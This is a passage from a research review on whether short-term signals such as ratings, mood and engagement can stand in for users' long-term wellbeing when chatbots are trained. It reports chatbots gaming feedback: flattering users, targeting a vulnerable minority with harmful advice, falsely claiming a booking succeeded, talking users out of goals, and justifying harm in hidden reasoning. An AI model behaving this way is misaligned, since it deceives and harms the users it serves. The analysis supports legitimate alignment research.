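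These reversals are compatible with the Netflix result. A company that tested for two weeks would probably have reached the right conclusion about Bing but rejected YouTube's improvement. Nine weeks might not have been enough for YouTube and would probably not have been enough for Facebook's filters.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Bing that gave users very poor search results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the ads looked better next to bad results. Nobody measured the bug's long-run effect, but Microsoft's researchers were sure that customers would eventually leave.

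They traced the problem to the company's goal of more searches, which they split into three factors:

searches per month = users per month × visits per user × searches per visit

People should visit a better search engine more often but need fewer searches per visit. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommended visits per user as the main metric to increase. This is a much better surrogate than total searches, though it was also misleading for three days in the later experiment.

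Other measurements were correct from the first day. People with the worse ranking needed more searches per visit and were less likely to click on a result and stay there for 30 seconds. Song and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person would visit more or less often the following week. Predictions based only on the number of past visits were no better than chance, while a model that added clicks, searches and other behaviour was right 72% of the time. The model predicted individual behaviour, not the effect of a change, but its accuracy suggests that a direct measure of success can be more useful than an autosurrogate when quality is at stake.

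### How records misled Pandora

The industry experts expect surrogates to be biased if a company learns them from ordinary user records, because unmeasured factors such as free time raise both early and later use. Two of the organizations nevertheless reported that effects on such surrogates were highly correlated with long-term effects. A biased surrogate can still lead to good decisions, but most companies have too few long-term experiments to know when their surrogates will fail.

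An experiment at the music service Pandora gives an idea of how large such biases can be. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pandora varied the number of advertisements for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months. In practice, the nine schedules ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 advertisements an hour. The researchers then asked whether they could have learned the same thing from records alone, using 18 million people on the normal schedule.

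| Method | Estimated effect of one more ad an hour on listening time |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on differences in advertisers' demand across cities and age groups | −11.5% |
| Changes in the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

(The last method covers only people who were already listening when the experiment began. For them, the experiment gave −2.3%.)

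All the estimates from records were too large, and the more sophisticated methods did worse than the simple one. A likely reason is that advertisers limit how often one person can hear the same advertisement in a day, so people who listen for many hours use up the available advertisements and then hear fewer per hour. The estimates therefore mixed the effect of listening time on advertising with the effect of advertising on listening time.

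The records wrongly suggested that more advertisements would make people less likely to buy the paid, ad-free subscription. In the experiment, people who heard more advertisements were more likely to buy it.

Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of advertisements directly, so they did not test a surrogate index. But a company that learns an index from records also has to separate causes from correlations. Although the Pandora data were unusually rich, the researchers could not have told from the data alone which estimate to trust.

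The experiment also shows that an early effect can have the right sign but be much too small. After a month or two, the response to advertisements was only about a third of its eventual size, and it took 12 to 15 months to settle. In a later Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took over a year to settle, but subscriptions took less than six months. How long a company has to wait therefore depends on which outcome it measures, even for the same change.

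Session length would have been a poor surrogate here. Only about 18% of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people using it on fewer days or giving it up. Goli and colleagues suggest that outside factors, such as the length of a commute, often determine how long a session lasts.

### Letting a surrogate choose the action

At Netflix, the index was used only to evaluate versions that people had already designed, whereas at *The Boston Globe* a surrogate index was used to choose which subscribers got a discount. Yang and colleagues found that this worked about as well as choosing by actual revenue, but their test was less conclusive than that result suggests.

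The policy was meant to maximize revenue over three years, but only 18 months of actual revenue were available when it was checked. Over that period, the policy trained on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the one trained on actual revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The data are therefore consistent with no loss or with a fairly costly one. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers, so the comparison depends on the other 28%. Only 806 people in the first experiment had received the discount.

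The estimated gain of $4–5 million needs similar care, because it is the sum of the gains that the surrogate index predicted for the two experiments, not a gain measured after three years. If the index overestimated those gains, the total is too high.

Policies that maximized a simpler surrogate, revenue over the first one to six months, did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. This is an exception to the rule that autosurrogates are hard to beat, probably because a discount lowers revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays. The index did better because it included what people read and used older records to relate early behaviour to later revenue. It still needed more than one month of data, because the discount lasted eight weeks and the first month couldn't show how subscribers would react when the price went back up.

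Spotify has used a similar idea for podcasts. Its usual system ranked shows by how likely a person was to listen to them. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports an experiment in which a new system ranked them by a learned estimate of their long-term value to that person. Eight weeks later, people with the new system were spending 1.7% more time listening to podcasts. In this case, optimizing a prediction of the future improved the real outcome. But like the *Globe*'s discount system, Spotify's could only choose among existing options, whereas training a chatbot changes the content itself.

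### What carries over to wellbeing

In most of these successes, short-term use predicted long-term use, or short-term use and revenue predicted long-term revenue. For wellbeing, the closest equivalent would be to give people the WHO-5 after two weeks and use their answers to predict their scores at three months. A mood report or a thumbs-up is not an autosurrogate for wellbeing, so the Netflix result provides little evidence about either.

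The chatbot trials give some indication of how such a surrogate would behave. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the small early disadvantage of personal advice had mostly disappeared by the follow-up. In the trial that blocked people's access to AI assistants, the reduction in loneliness later grew. Both effects changed in size but not direction, much as on the platforms, though two trials are far too few to establish a pattern.

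Long-term use is itself a doubtful guide to wellbeing. When Bing's results got worse, people eventually searched less because they noticed that they weren't finding what they wanted. But someone whose chatbot always takes her side in arguments may never connect it with her worsening marriage, so she may have no reason to stop using it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot was popular even though it appeared to harm people's social lives.

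Reversals may also be more common for chatbots than the platforms' overall record suggests. The platforms mostly tested small changes of a familiar kind, while the reversals came mainly from changes in quality. Chatbot updates often change the quality of the chatbot's advice, its honesty or its willingness to disagree, which is closer to removing a clickbait filter than to adjusting a list of recommended films.

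The Netflix study would also be hard to repeat for wellbeing because the effects are so small. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new version and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, but it saw no effect on general wellbeing.

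To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups to answer the follow-up questionnaire. Repeating this for 200 experiments would take about 2.5 million completed questionnaires. With fewer responses, nearly every long-term result would be "no significant effect", and a surrogate could match almost all of them without containing any information about wellbeing.

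Even a reliable autosurrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people optimize for it. One of the experts in *Evaluating for the long term* gave the example of a team that finds engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. The team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 goes up, but the team can no longer use its past experiments to predict engagement on day 60.

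## What happens when chatbots are trained on predictors of users' future states?

In the trials that followed people for weeks, researchers set each chatbot's behaviour by hand and measured the signals. Other researchers have used an algorithm to train chatbots to increase the signals. Their first systems rewarded the chatbot for the user's next reaction, such as laughing or typing a long reply. More recent ones base the reward on a prediction of how the user will feel several turns later. These experiments provide a good deal of evidence about side effects, but none measured how users were doing weeks afterwards.

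### Rewarding laughter, long chats and return visits

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, let people chat online with more than 40 small chatbots and collected 14,232 pairs of messages and replies. They trained new chatbots on these conversations, using a reward that gave points when the person sounded happier, typed more, kept talking or laughed (a program counted each "ha"). Replies also earned points for matching the meaning of the person's message and for asking a question. Then 90 paid workers talked to the new chatbots and rated them.

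Chatbots trained without a KL penalty earned reward in the easiest way, by asking a question every turn and always writing the maximum length, which produced nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, they wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. People reacted to them more positively than to the model that training had started from, but didn't rate their quality any higher. So the reward went up in conversations with real people, while the quality it stood for stayed about the same.

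Ratings also varied with the training signal. Of the chatbots trained on a single signal, the one rewarded for happier messages was rated highest, at 15.4 out of 35. The one trained on explicit votes got 13.0, probably because people rarely voted.

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company fitted a reward model to its users' behaviour. The chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-*n* sampling). This made conversations up to 70% longer without changing the chatbot itself.

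The company also ran a 30-day test on new users to compare three things the reward model could predict, including whether the user would press a button to ask for a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
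| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the ranking is not certain, but a company that chose its reward by conversation length would probably have picked the worst of the three for retention. Length also depends on things other than the quality of replies, since conversations became 3% shorter when the company added a one-second delay. The paper reports no measure of wellbeing or harm, so readers cannot tell whether the extra visits did people any good.

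In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) looked for side effects. They used 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public to train models that predicted how a user would respond to a reply. For each test conversation, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies, and the researchers used one of these models to select one. Paid raters compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for bad behaviour.

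| Signal used to choose replies | Raters' net preference over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that the replies chosen to get an answer got one by provoking people. Raters most liked the replies chosen to get long answers, even though more of them were unfriendly, so a company that relied on the raters would have missed the problem.

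Choosing replies that were likely to get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. Someone who wants to talk about her father's death is unlikely to answer any honest reply joyfully, so choosing for joy favours changing the subject.

### How RLFF-ESC learns from simulated futures

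A user's next message arrives in seconds, but a good reply to someone in distress may take longer to help. Researchers who want to reward later effects without waiting for them have turned to simulation. Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, call their system RLFF-ESC, short for reinforcement learning from future-oriented feedback for emotional support conversations. It works in five steps:

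1. A chatbot with 7 billion parameters reads the start of a conversation in which someone describes a problem, and writes four possible replies.
2. For each reply, a language model ten times larger plays the user, and the two continue the conversation for up to eight turns.
3. After each turn, the larger model also acts as a critic. It judges whether the user's problem has been solved on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" (−1) to "significantly better" (+1). The simulation stops when the score passes a threshold or the turns run out.
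4. The researchers calculate a reward for each of the original replies and convert it into a yes-or-no label for whether the reply worked. They fit a small reward model to predict this label from the conversation and the reply.
5. The chatbot writes groups of replies to many conversations, and the reward model scores them. Training makes replies that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty. The chatbot also gets a small reward for writing out its reasoning in a set format before it replies.

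The reward in the fourth step is

reward = ½ (final score + 1 / number of turns)

The second term favours speed. A reply gets 0.55 if the simulated user reaches a score of 0.6 after two turns, almost as much as the 0.56 it gets if the user reaches a perfect 1 after eight turns. This may suit a minor worry, but for someone deciding whether to leave her husband, it favours quick relief over a longer conversation that helps her more.

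To test the trained chatbot, the researchers had GPT-4o play both the user and the critic. On one collection of problems, 41.5% of its conversations succeeded, compared with 16.9% for the same model with a simple prompt and 28.5% for the best rival method. On a second collection, it beat the best rival by only about two percentage points. Three annotators with a background in psychology compared replies for 100 conversations and preferred RLFF-ESC's to the best rival's 74% of the time.

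To check the critic, other annotators read 100 conversations and judged whether each user's problem had been solved. The critic's judgments matched their majority view about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, so its judgments of transcripts are similar to a person's. But neither a person's judgments nor the critic's can show what happens after the conversation ends.

In one published example, a simulated user can't sleep because of stress at work. The chatbot suggests setting aside a few minutes a day for reflection, the user says this makes her hopeful, and the critic records a success. A real person could say the same thing and still be unable to sleep three weeks later.

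No real person used RLFF-ESC in the study, so there were no users to follow up. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess changes in users' emotions, but they plan to. They describe their aim as lasting emotional improvement, but their reward covers at most eight future turns of the same conversation.

### Simulated users in 2026

More recent systems assign credit to individual replies more carefully. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, one for each of three kinds of empathy. At the origin, all the needs are met. Each reply earns a reward equal to how much closer it brings the user to the origin, plus credit for progress later in the conversation. These changes in distance add up to the total progress, so the chatbot gains nothing overall by upsetting a user and then comforting her.

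*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes NeMo, a system that looks up to three turns ahead. NeMo gives separate rewards for soothing the user and for helping her think, and adjusts the balance to her current state. A very upset user mainly needs comfort, while a calmer one can use advice. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that a user may want reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance.

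Both MICA and NeMo made large gains on the kind of simulation they had trained on and much smaller gains elsewhere:

| System | Score from related simulation | Separate score |
|---|---|---|
| MICA, compared with the untrained model | 68.9 → 84.2 | Emotional intelligence test: 74.0 → 75.7 |
| NeMo, compared with the best earlier method | 66.9 → 79.1 | Overall reply quality (1 to 5): 2.70 → 2.74 |

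The separate scores may measure other skills, but the same pattern would appear if the chatbots had partly learned which replies get good results from a particular simulator. A simulated user is itself a surrogate for a real one, and training selects replies for their effect on the simulated user. Bo and colleagues asked people to check that their simulator's behaviour was reasonable, and found that replacing the language model behind it left the ranking of earlier methods much the same. Both checks are useful, but neither compares the simulated users with what happened to real users after the conversation.

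### How a chatbot learned to target vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a chatbot would learn if some users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

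The experiments used four settings. In the first, users told a therapist chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In the second, they tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. In the third, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and in the fourth, they asked about politics.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. The booking chatbot told users it had booked their trip when it hadn't, because they couldn't see the failed attempt and gave worse ratings when it admitted the error.

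In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Most users preferred sound advice, while the others, whom the researchers call gameable, gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. The background text described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

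Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the text didn't mention gullibility, because other cues differed between the groups. The chatbot learned this without being told to look for vulnerable people, because the policy that earns the highest reward gives each kind of user the responses they reward.

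This would barely change average wellbeing. Suppose a chatbot lowers the WHO-5 scores of 2% of its users by 10 points, enough to matter to a patient, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by 0.2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 20, a company would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the other 98% instead gained a quarter of a point each, the average would rise.

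### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, filtering caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through.

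In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a judge to recognize as harmful and for a user to notice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful chatbots and the original model. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as it had before training. When the researchers let one of these chatbots write private notes before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who trains for wellbeing therefore can't treat such reasoning as evidence that the advice is good for users.

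The experiments don't show how common gameable users are, because the researchers decided how simulated users would rate replies. They used models that are small and old by current standards, though they got similar results with several other models of up to 27 billion parameters. The same problem can arise wherever a small minority of users rewards replies that harm them and the chatbot can recognize that minority. In that case, a higher average rating doesn't show that the minority is safe.

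### What happened with GPT-4o

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which used people's ratings as an extra reward, is the best-documented case involving real users. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a surrogate to a reward can thus do harm by weakening a better signal, even if the surrogate is useful by itself.

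OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Results from trial users were also good, but some expert testers were uneasy, mainly about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

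Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours.

The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the update won its user test because people came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. But the update can't explain everything, because the same investigation, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), says that the company's leaders had already received a flood of strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

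OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and to let volunteers try some models earlier. In its first statement, it also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI had also added reminders to take a break and worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for judging long conversations.

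OpenAI doesn't explain in these announcements how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much it counts in training. In the August statement, OpenAI adds that it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In the four-week steering trial, however, a stronger wish for AI companionship did not come with better emotional health.

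Even lasting satisfaction does not show whether a chatbot is good for someone. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users who were attached to it protested. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model every day. It may have helped many of them, but a measure of long-term satisfaction would count all of them as successes, including any who had become dependent on it.

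### Training on wellbeing measured weeks later

No public study appears to have trained a chatbot on people's wellbeing measured weeks or months after they used it, though a company may have done so privately. Of the developers of the systems above, Chai followed its users for the longest, but it measured whether they came back, and it trained its reward model on what they did during conversations.

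Such training would have an advantage over thumbs-up ratings. If flattering advice led people into a quarrel that made them miserable within a month, their answers to a questionnaire at three months would lower the chatbot's reward. But the chatbot would also have those three months to influence how people answer.

### Changing how people answer the questionnaire

Wellbeing questionnaires rely on people's judgments of their own lives. On the WHO-5, for example, a person's answer about how often she has felt cheerful depends on how she felt, what she remembers, and what she thinks counts as cheerful. A chatbot that talks to her every day can influence all three.

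Suppose the chatbot keeps telling a user that she is coping better than most people would. She feels no different, but on three of the questionnaire's five questions she now chooses an answer one step higher. Each step is worth 4 points out of 100, so her score rises by 12, which is above the 10-point threshold for a meaningful change. If replies like these raise scores, training will make the chatbot give them more often.

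A randomized trial doesn't solve this. It can show that the chatbot caused the higher scores, but not whether people felt better or only described themselves differently. The scores also can't be compared with the older data, because a 60 from someone who has used this chatbot no longer means the same thing.

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot has improved people's wellbeing or only changed how they judge their lives. A good therapist also changes how people see their lives, and someone who stops treating every setback as a disaster really is better off. The sycophantic chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues seems to have done the opposite, making people's standards harder to satisfy. Comparing people's answers with evidence that doesn't rely on their own judgement, such as sleep records, would help to tell these cases apart.

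### Changing what people want

A chatbot can also raise satisfaction by changing people's goals. The booking chatbot did this in a small way when it made users doubt that they wanted to travel. Once a user no longer wanted a trip, the chatbot's inability to book it stopped counting as a failure.

Anderson and colleagues want training to reward steady progress towards a person's own goals. Someone who hopes to make peace with her sister may need months of awkward phone calls. If the chatbot persuades her that she is better off without her sister and should take up running instead, she can report good progress within a week.

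Williams and colleagues built a setting in which the chatbot could earn higher ratings by changing what users did. The users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The researchers describe this setting as unrealistic, but a similar incentive would exist whenever a person's choices affect her later answers.

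In theory, a chatbot has more incentive to change what users want when its reward depends on outcomes further in the future. A chatbot rewarded for a single reply gains little from changing what a user will want next month, but one rewarded for the user's answers in three months can gain from that change for as long as it lasts. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over up to ten steps and did not find significantly more harmful behaviour than with one or two, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

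A company would also have to decide whether to score outcomes by what users wanted at the start or by what they want later. Suppose that in January a woman wants to save her marriage. She talks to a chatbot every day, and by April she is glad to have left her husband. Scoring the outcome by her January wishes would penalize the chatbot even if the conversations helped her see that her husband was mistreating her. The company could use her April wishes instead, but that would reward the chatbot just as much for talking her out of a good marriage.

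## What makes a surrogate safer to optimize?

Before training a chatbot on an early signal, a company can check whether past changes that raised the signal also raised later wellbeing. Medical statisticians ask the same question about surrogate endpoints. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) provides a widely used way to answer it.

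### Validation across trials

Buyse and colleagues evaluate surrogates with two R² values, each giving the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The individual-level R² measures how strongly better surrogate scores are associated with better outcomes among patients on the same treatment. The trial-level R² measures how strongly larger treatment effects on the surrogate are associated with larger effects on the outcome across different trials.

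Suppose a company has tested five new chat styles and followed everyone for three months. The effects below are invented and in points out of 100.

| Trial | Evening mood | WHO-5 at two weeks | WHO-5 at three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Within each trial, people in a better mood may well do better later. Across the trials, however, effects on mood account for only 20% of the variation in effects at three months, and the styles that raise mood most tend to do slightly worse. Effects on the two-week WHO-5 account for 80%. The best-fitting line is

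three-month effect = 0.2 + 0.4 × two-week effect

If a sixth style raises the two-week score by 3 points, the line predicts a gain of 1.4 points at three months. But with only five trials, the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.1 to 2.7, even if the company knows all the effects exactly. A high R² from a few trials can still leave the company unsure whether a change is worth making.

Buyse and colleagues tried their method on four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. Four trials were too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave them 50 units to compare. The time until a patient's cancer progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. But using it would save only a modest amount of time, because most patients died within a year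 of progression.

Buyse and colleagues also examined a trial of interferon for an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. They asked whether the change in a patient's vision after six months could stand in for the change after a year. Although this is an autosurrogate, its R² was only 0.69 across hospitals and 0.48 across patients, which they judged too low. A company would therefore have to validate even the two-week WHO-5 as a surrogate for the three-month score.

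Chance can also make a bad surrogate look good, because researchers see only estimates of each trial's effects. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening affected neither late-stage cancers nor deaths. A simple regression still found a significant link between the estimated effects on late-stage cancers and on deaths in 94% of the sets. If one group happens to get fewer late-stage cancers, it will usually have fewer cancer deaths too, so the errors in the two estimates rise and fall together. The same would happen in a chatbot trial if chance put more cheerful people in one group.

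Medical researchers don't always hold surrogates to this standard. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviews studies of whether the time patients live without their cancer growing can stand in for how long they live overall. Of the 47 studies that declared this surrogate valid, 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no numerical support.

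### Choosing a surrogate from past experiments

Technology companies have far more trials to learn from than doctors do. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to combine three short-term metrics into one surrogate. They judge a surrogate by how closely its estimated effect tracks the true effect on the long-term outcome:

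quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on the surrogate)

Here ρ is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the surrogate and on the outcome. Estimates of the effect on the surrogate become less noisy as experiments include more users, so the best surrogate depends on how many users the company can include. In an invented example, the two-week WHO-5 has a ρ of 0.8, but in a small experiment its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Evening mood has a ρ of 0.4, but in an experiment of the same size its noise variance is a quarter of the variance of its true effects.

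| Surrogate | Quality in a small experiment | Quality with 100 times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 at two weeks | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Evening mood | 0.36 | 0.40 |

It may be sensible for the company with few users to judge one small change by mood, even though mood has the weaker link to wellbeing. But that is a poor reason to train on mood, because training combines feedback from so many conversations that the noise largely averages out, while the weak link remains.

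On held-out experiments, Tripuraneni and colleagues' combined surrogate had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric. If effects follow bell curves centred on zero, a surrogate of that quality gets the direction of the effect right about 60% of the time. Many of those effects are probably too small for the direction to matter much, but the surrogate is still a weak guide.

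Some companies can measure the outcome they care about during an experiment, but too imprecisely to rely on it. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends making decisions with a weighted average:

*a* × effect on the surrogate + (1 − *a*) × effect on the outcome

Chou estimated the best weights from 15 Netflix experiments with 50 test arms. The surrogate metric was called clicks and the outcome metric was called plays. Clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes as plays. To keep shared noise from creating a link between them, Chou split each experiment's users in two and compared the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other.

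At the median size of about 5 million people per group, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. With 25 million people per group, plays got about 90% of the weight, while clicks got all of it below about 2 million. A wellbeing trial would have only thousands of participants, so the blend might put nearly all the weight on the surrogate unless the effects were large. The company would also have to wait three months for the long-term measure.

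Chou's simulations show why a larger experiment doesn't fix a bad surrogate. When a change had no effect on the outcome, a rule based only on the surrogate approved it more often as the experiment grew. Such a change can still affect the surrogate, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect that effect.

Both methods assume that the next experiment will resemble the past ones. This is often reasonable for a routine product change, but training a policy to raise the surrogate is not routine. Suppose a chatbot's past updates differed mainly in how clearly it explained things. Clearer explanations raised both mood and wellbeing, so the trial-level R² was close to 1. If training then makes the chatbot more flattering, the high R² is no evidence about how this will affect wellbeing, because none of the past updates changed how much it flattered users.

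A company could reduce this problem by including policies it has already trained on the surrogate, some lightly and some heavily. If a relation fitted to the lightly trained policies correctly predicts the long-term effects of the heavily trained ones, the company has some reason to trust that relation for the next step.

### Softer surrogates for a chatbot people keep using

Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index for treatments that end, such as job training. A chatbot continues to influence people after its developer has measured the surrogate.

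In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) forecast long-term effects one period at a time. They use each period's measurements to predict the next period's for people who still have the new version, until they reach the date they care about. They compared their forecasts with the real later effects in two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. Their method had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed the early effect would stay constant.

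Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, consider policies that make a long series of decisions, including ones the old policy never made. They assume that people with the same early history have the same expected future whether the old policy or the new one continues. The usual surrogacy condition would require this for every possible policy, including one that stopped helping people altogether. They also assume that every early history that occurs under the new policy sometimes occurs under the old one.

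For example, suppose 70% of patients on a new drug are recovering by the fifth day, compared with 50% on the old drug. If recovering patients who stay on their drug do equally well from then on with either one, doctors can estimate the new drug's long-term benefit from five days of data.

Nam and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. In simulated treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the old policy had a value of −0.18 and the new one −0.01. Predictions of the new policy's value made after a tenth of the treatment period were off by 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.02 when 500 simulated patients were followed to the end.

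The method did less well in simulated HIV care, where the old policy had a value of 337 and the new one 405. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 68. After a tenth of the period, the four versions of the method had errors of 51 to 67. (The paper labels all these figures mean squared errors, but they look like plain errors. Several crude forecasts score about 404, which is almost exactly how far off a forecast of zero would be.)

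For a chatbot, the assumption means that two people with identical first weeks can expect the same wellbeing at three months, even if one spends the remaining time talking to a flattering chatbot. Training a policy to improve people's first weeks makes the assumption less likely to hold, because the policy may produce good first weeks in ways that don't last.

### Adding measures that should move the other way

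In the chatbot trials, mood and ratings did not reflect changes in people's dependence on the chatbot or their time with others. A company could add both measures to its index, counting more dependence and less time with others against the chatbot. Chou similarly suggests multiplying customer complaints by −1 before adding them to a blend. The weights should come from trials, because greater dependence has not always been associated with worse wellbeing.

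A wider index can still fail. Suppose the company subtracts reported reliance from mood and divides the result by two. Training can reinforce three kinds of behaviour, with these invented effects:

| Behaviour | Mood | Reported reliance | Index | Later wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical help | +3 | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Flattering the user | +6 | +5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Saying that daily chats are a healthy habit | +1 | −4 | +2.5 | −0.5 |

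If the company trained the chatbot on mood alone, the chatbot would learn to flatter users. The index avoids that, but telling users that daily chats are healthy scores higher on it than giving them practical help. This is because users who hear that message stop describing themselves as reliant, although they use the chatbot as much as before.

Adding time with friends to the measure would help if the chatbot were replacing those friends. But if the company relied on users' own estimates, the chatbot could learn to persuade users to count every brief exchange with a colleague as time with a friend. Phone records would be harder to influence, though many people would reasonably refuse to share them.

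The company can also keep one measure out of the reward and use it only as a check. If the index rises during training while the held-out measure stays flat or gets worse, training is probably raising the score without helping people. This check stops working if the company repeatedly picks the version that does best on the held-out measure, because it is then optimizing that measure too.

### Limiting how far training can go

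*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't correct it.

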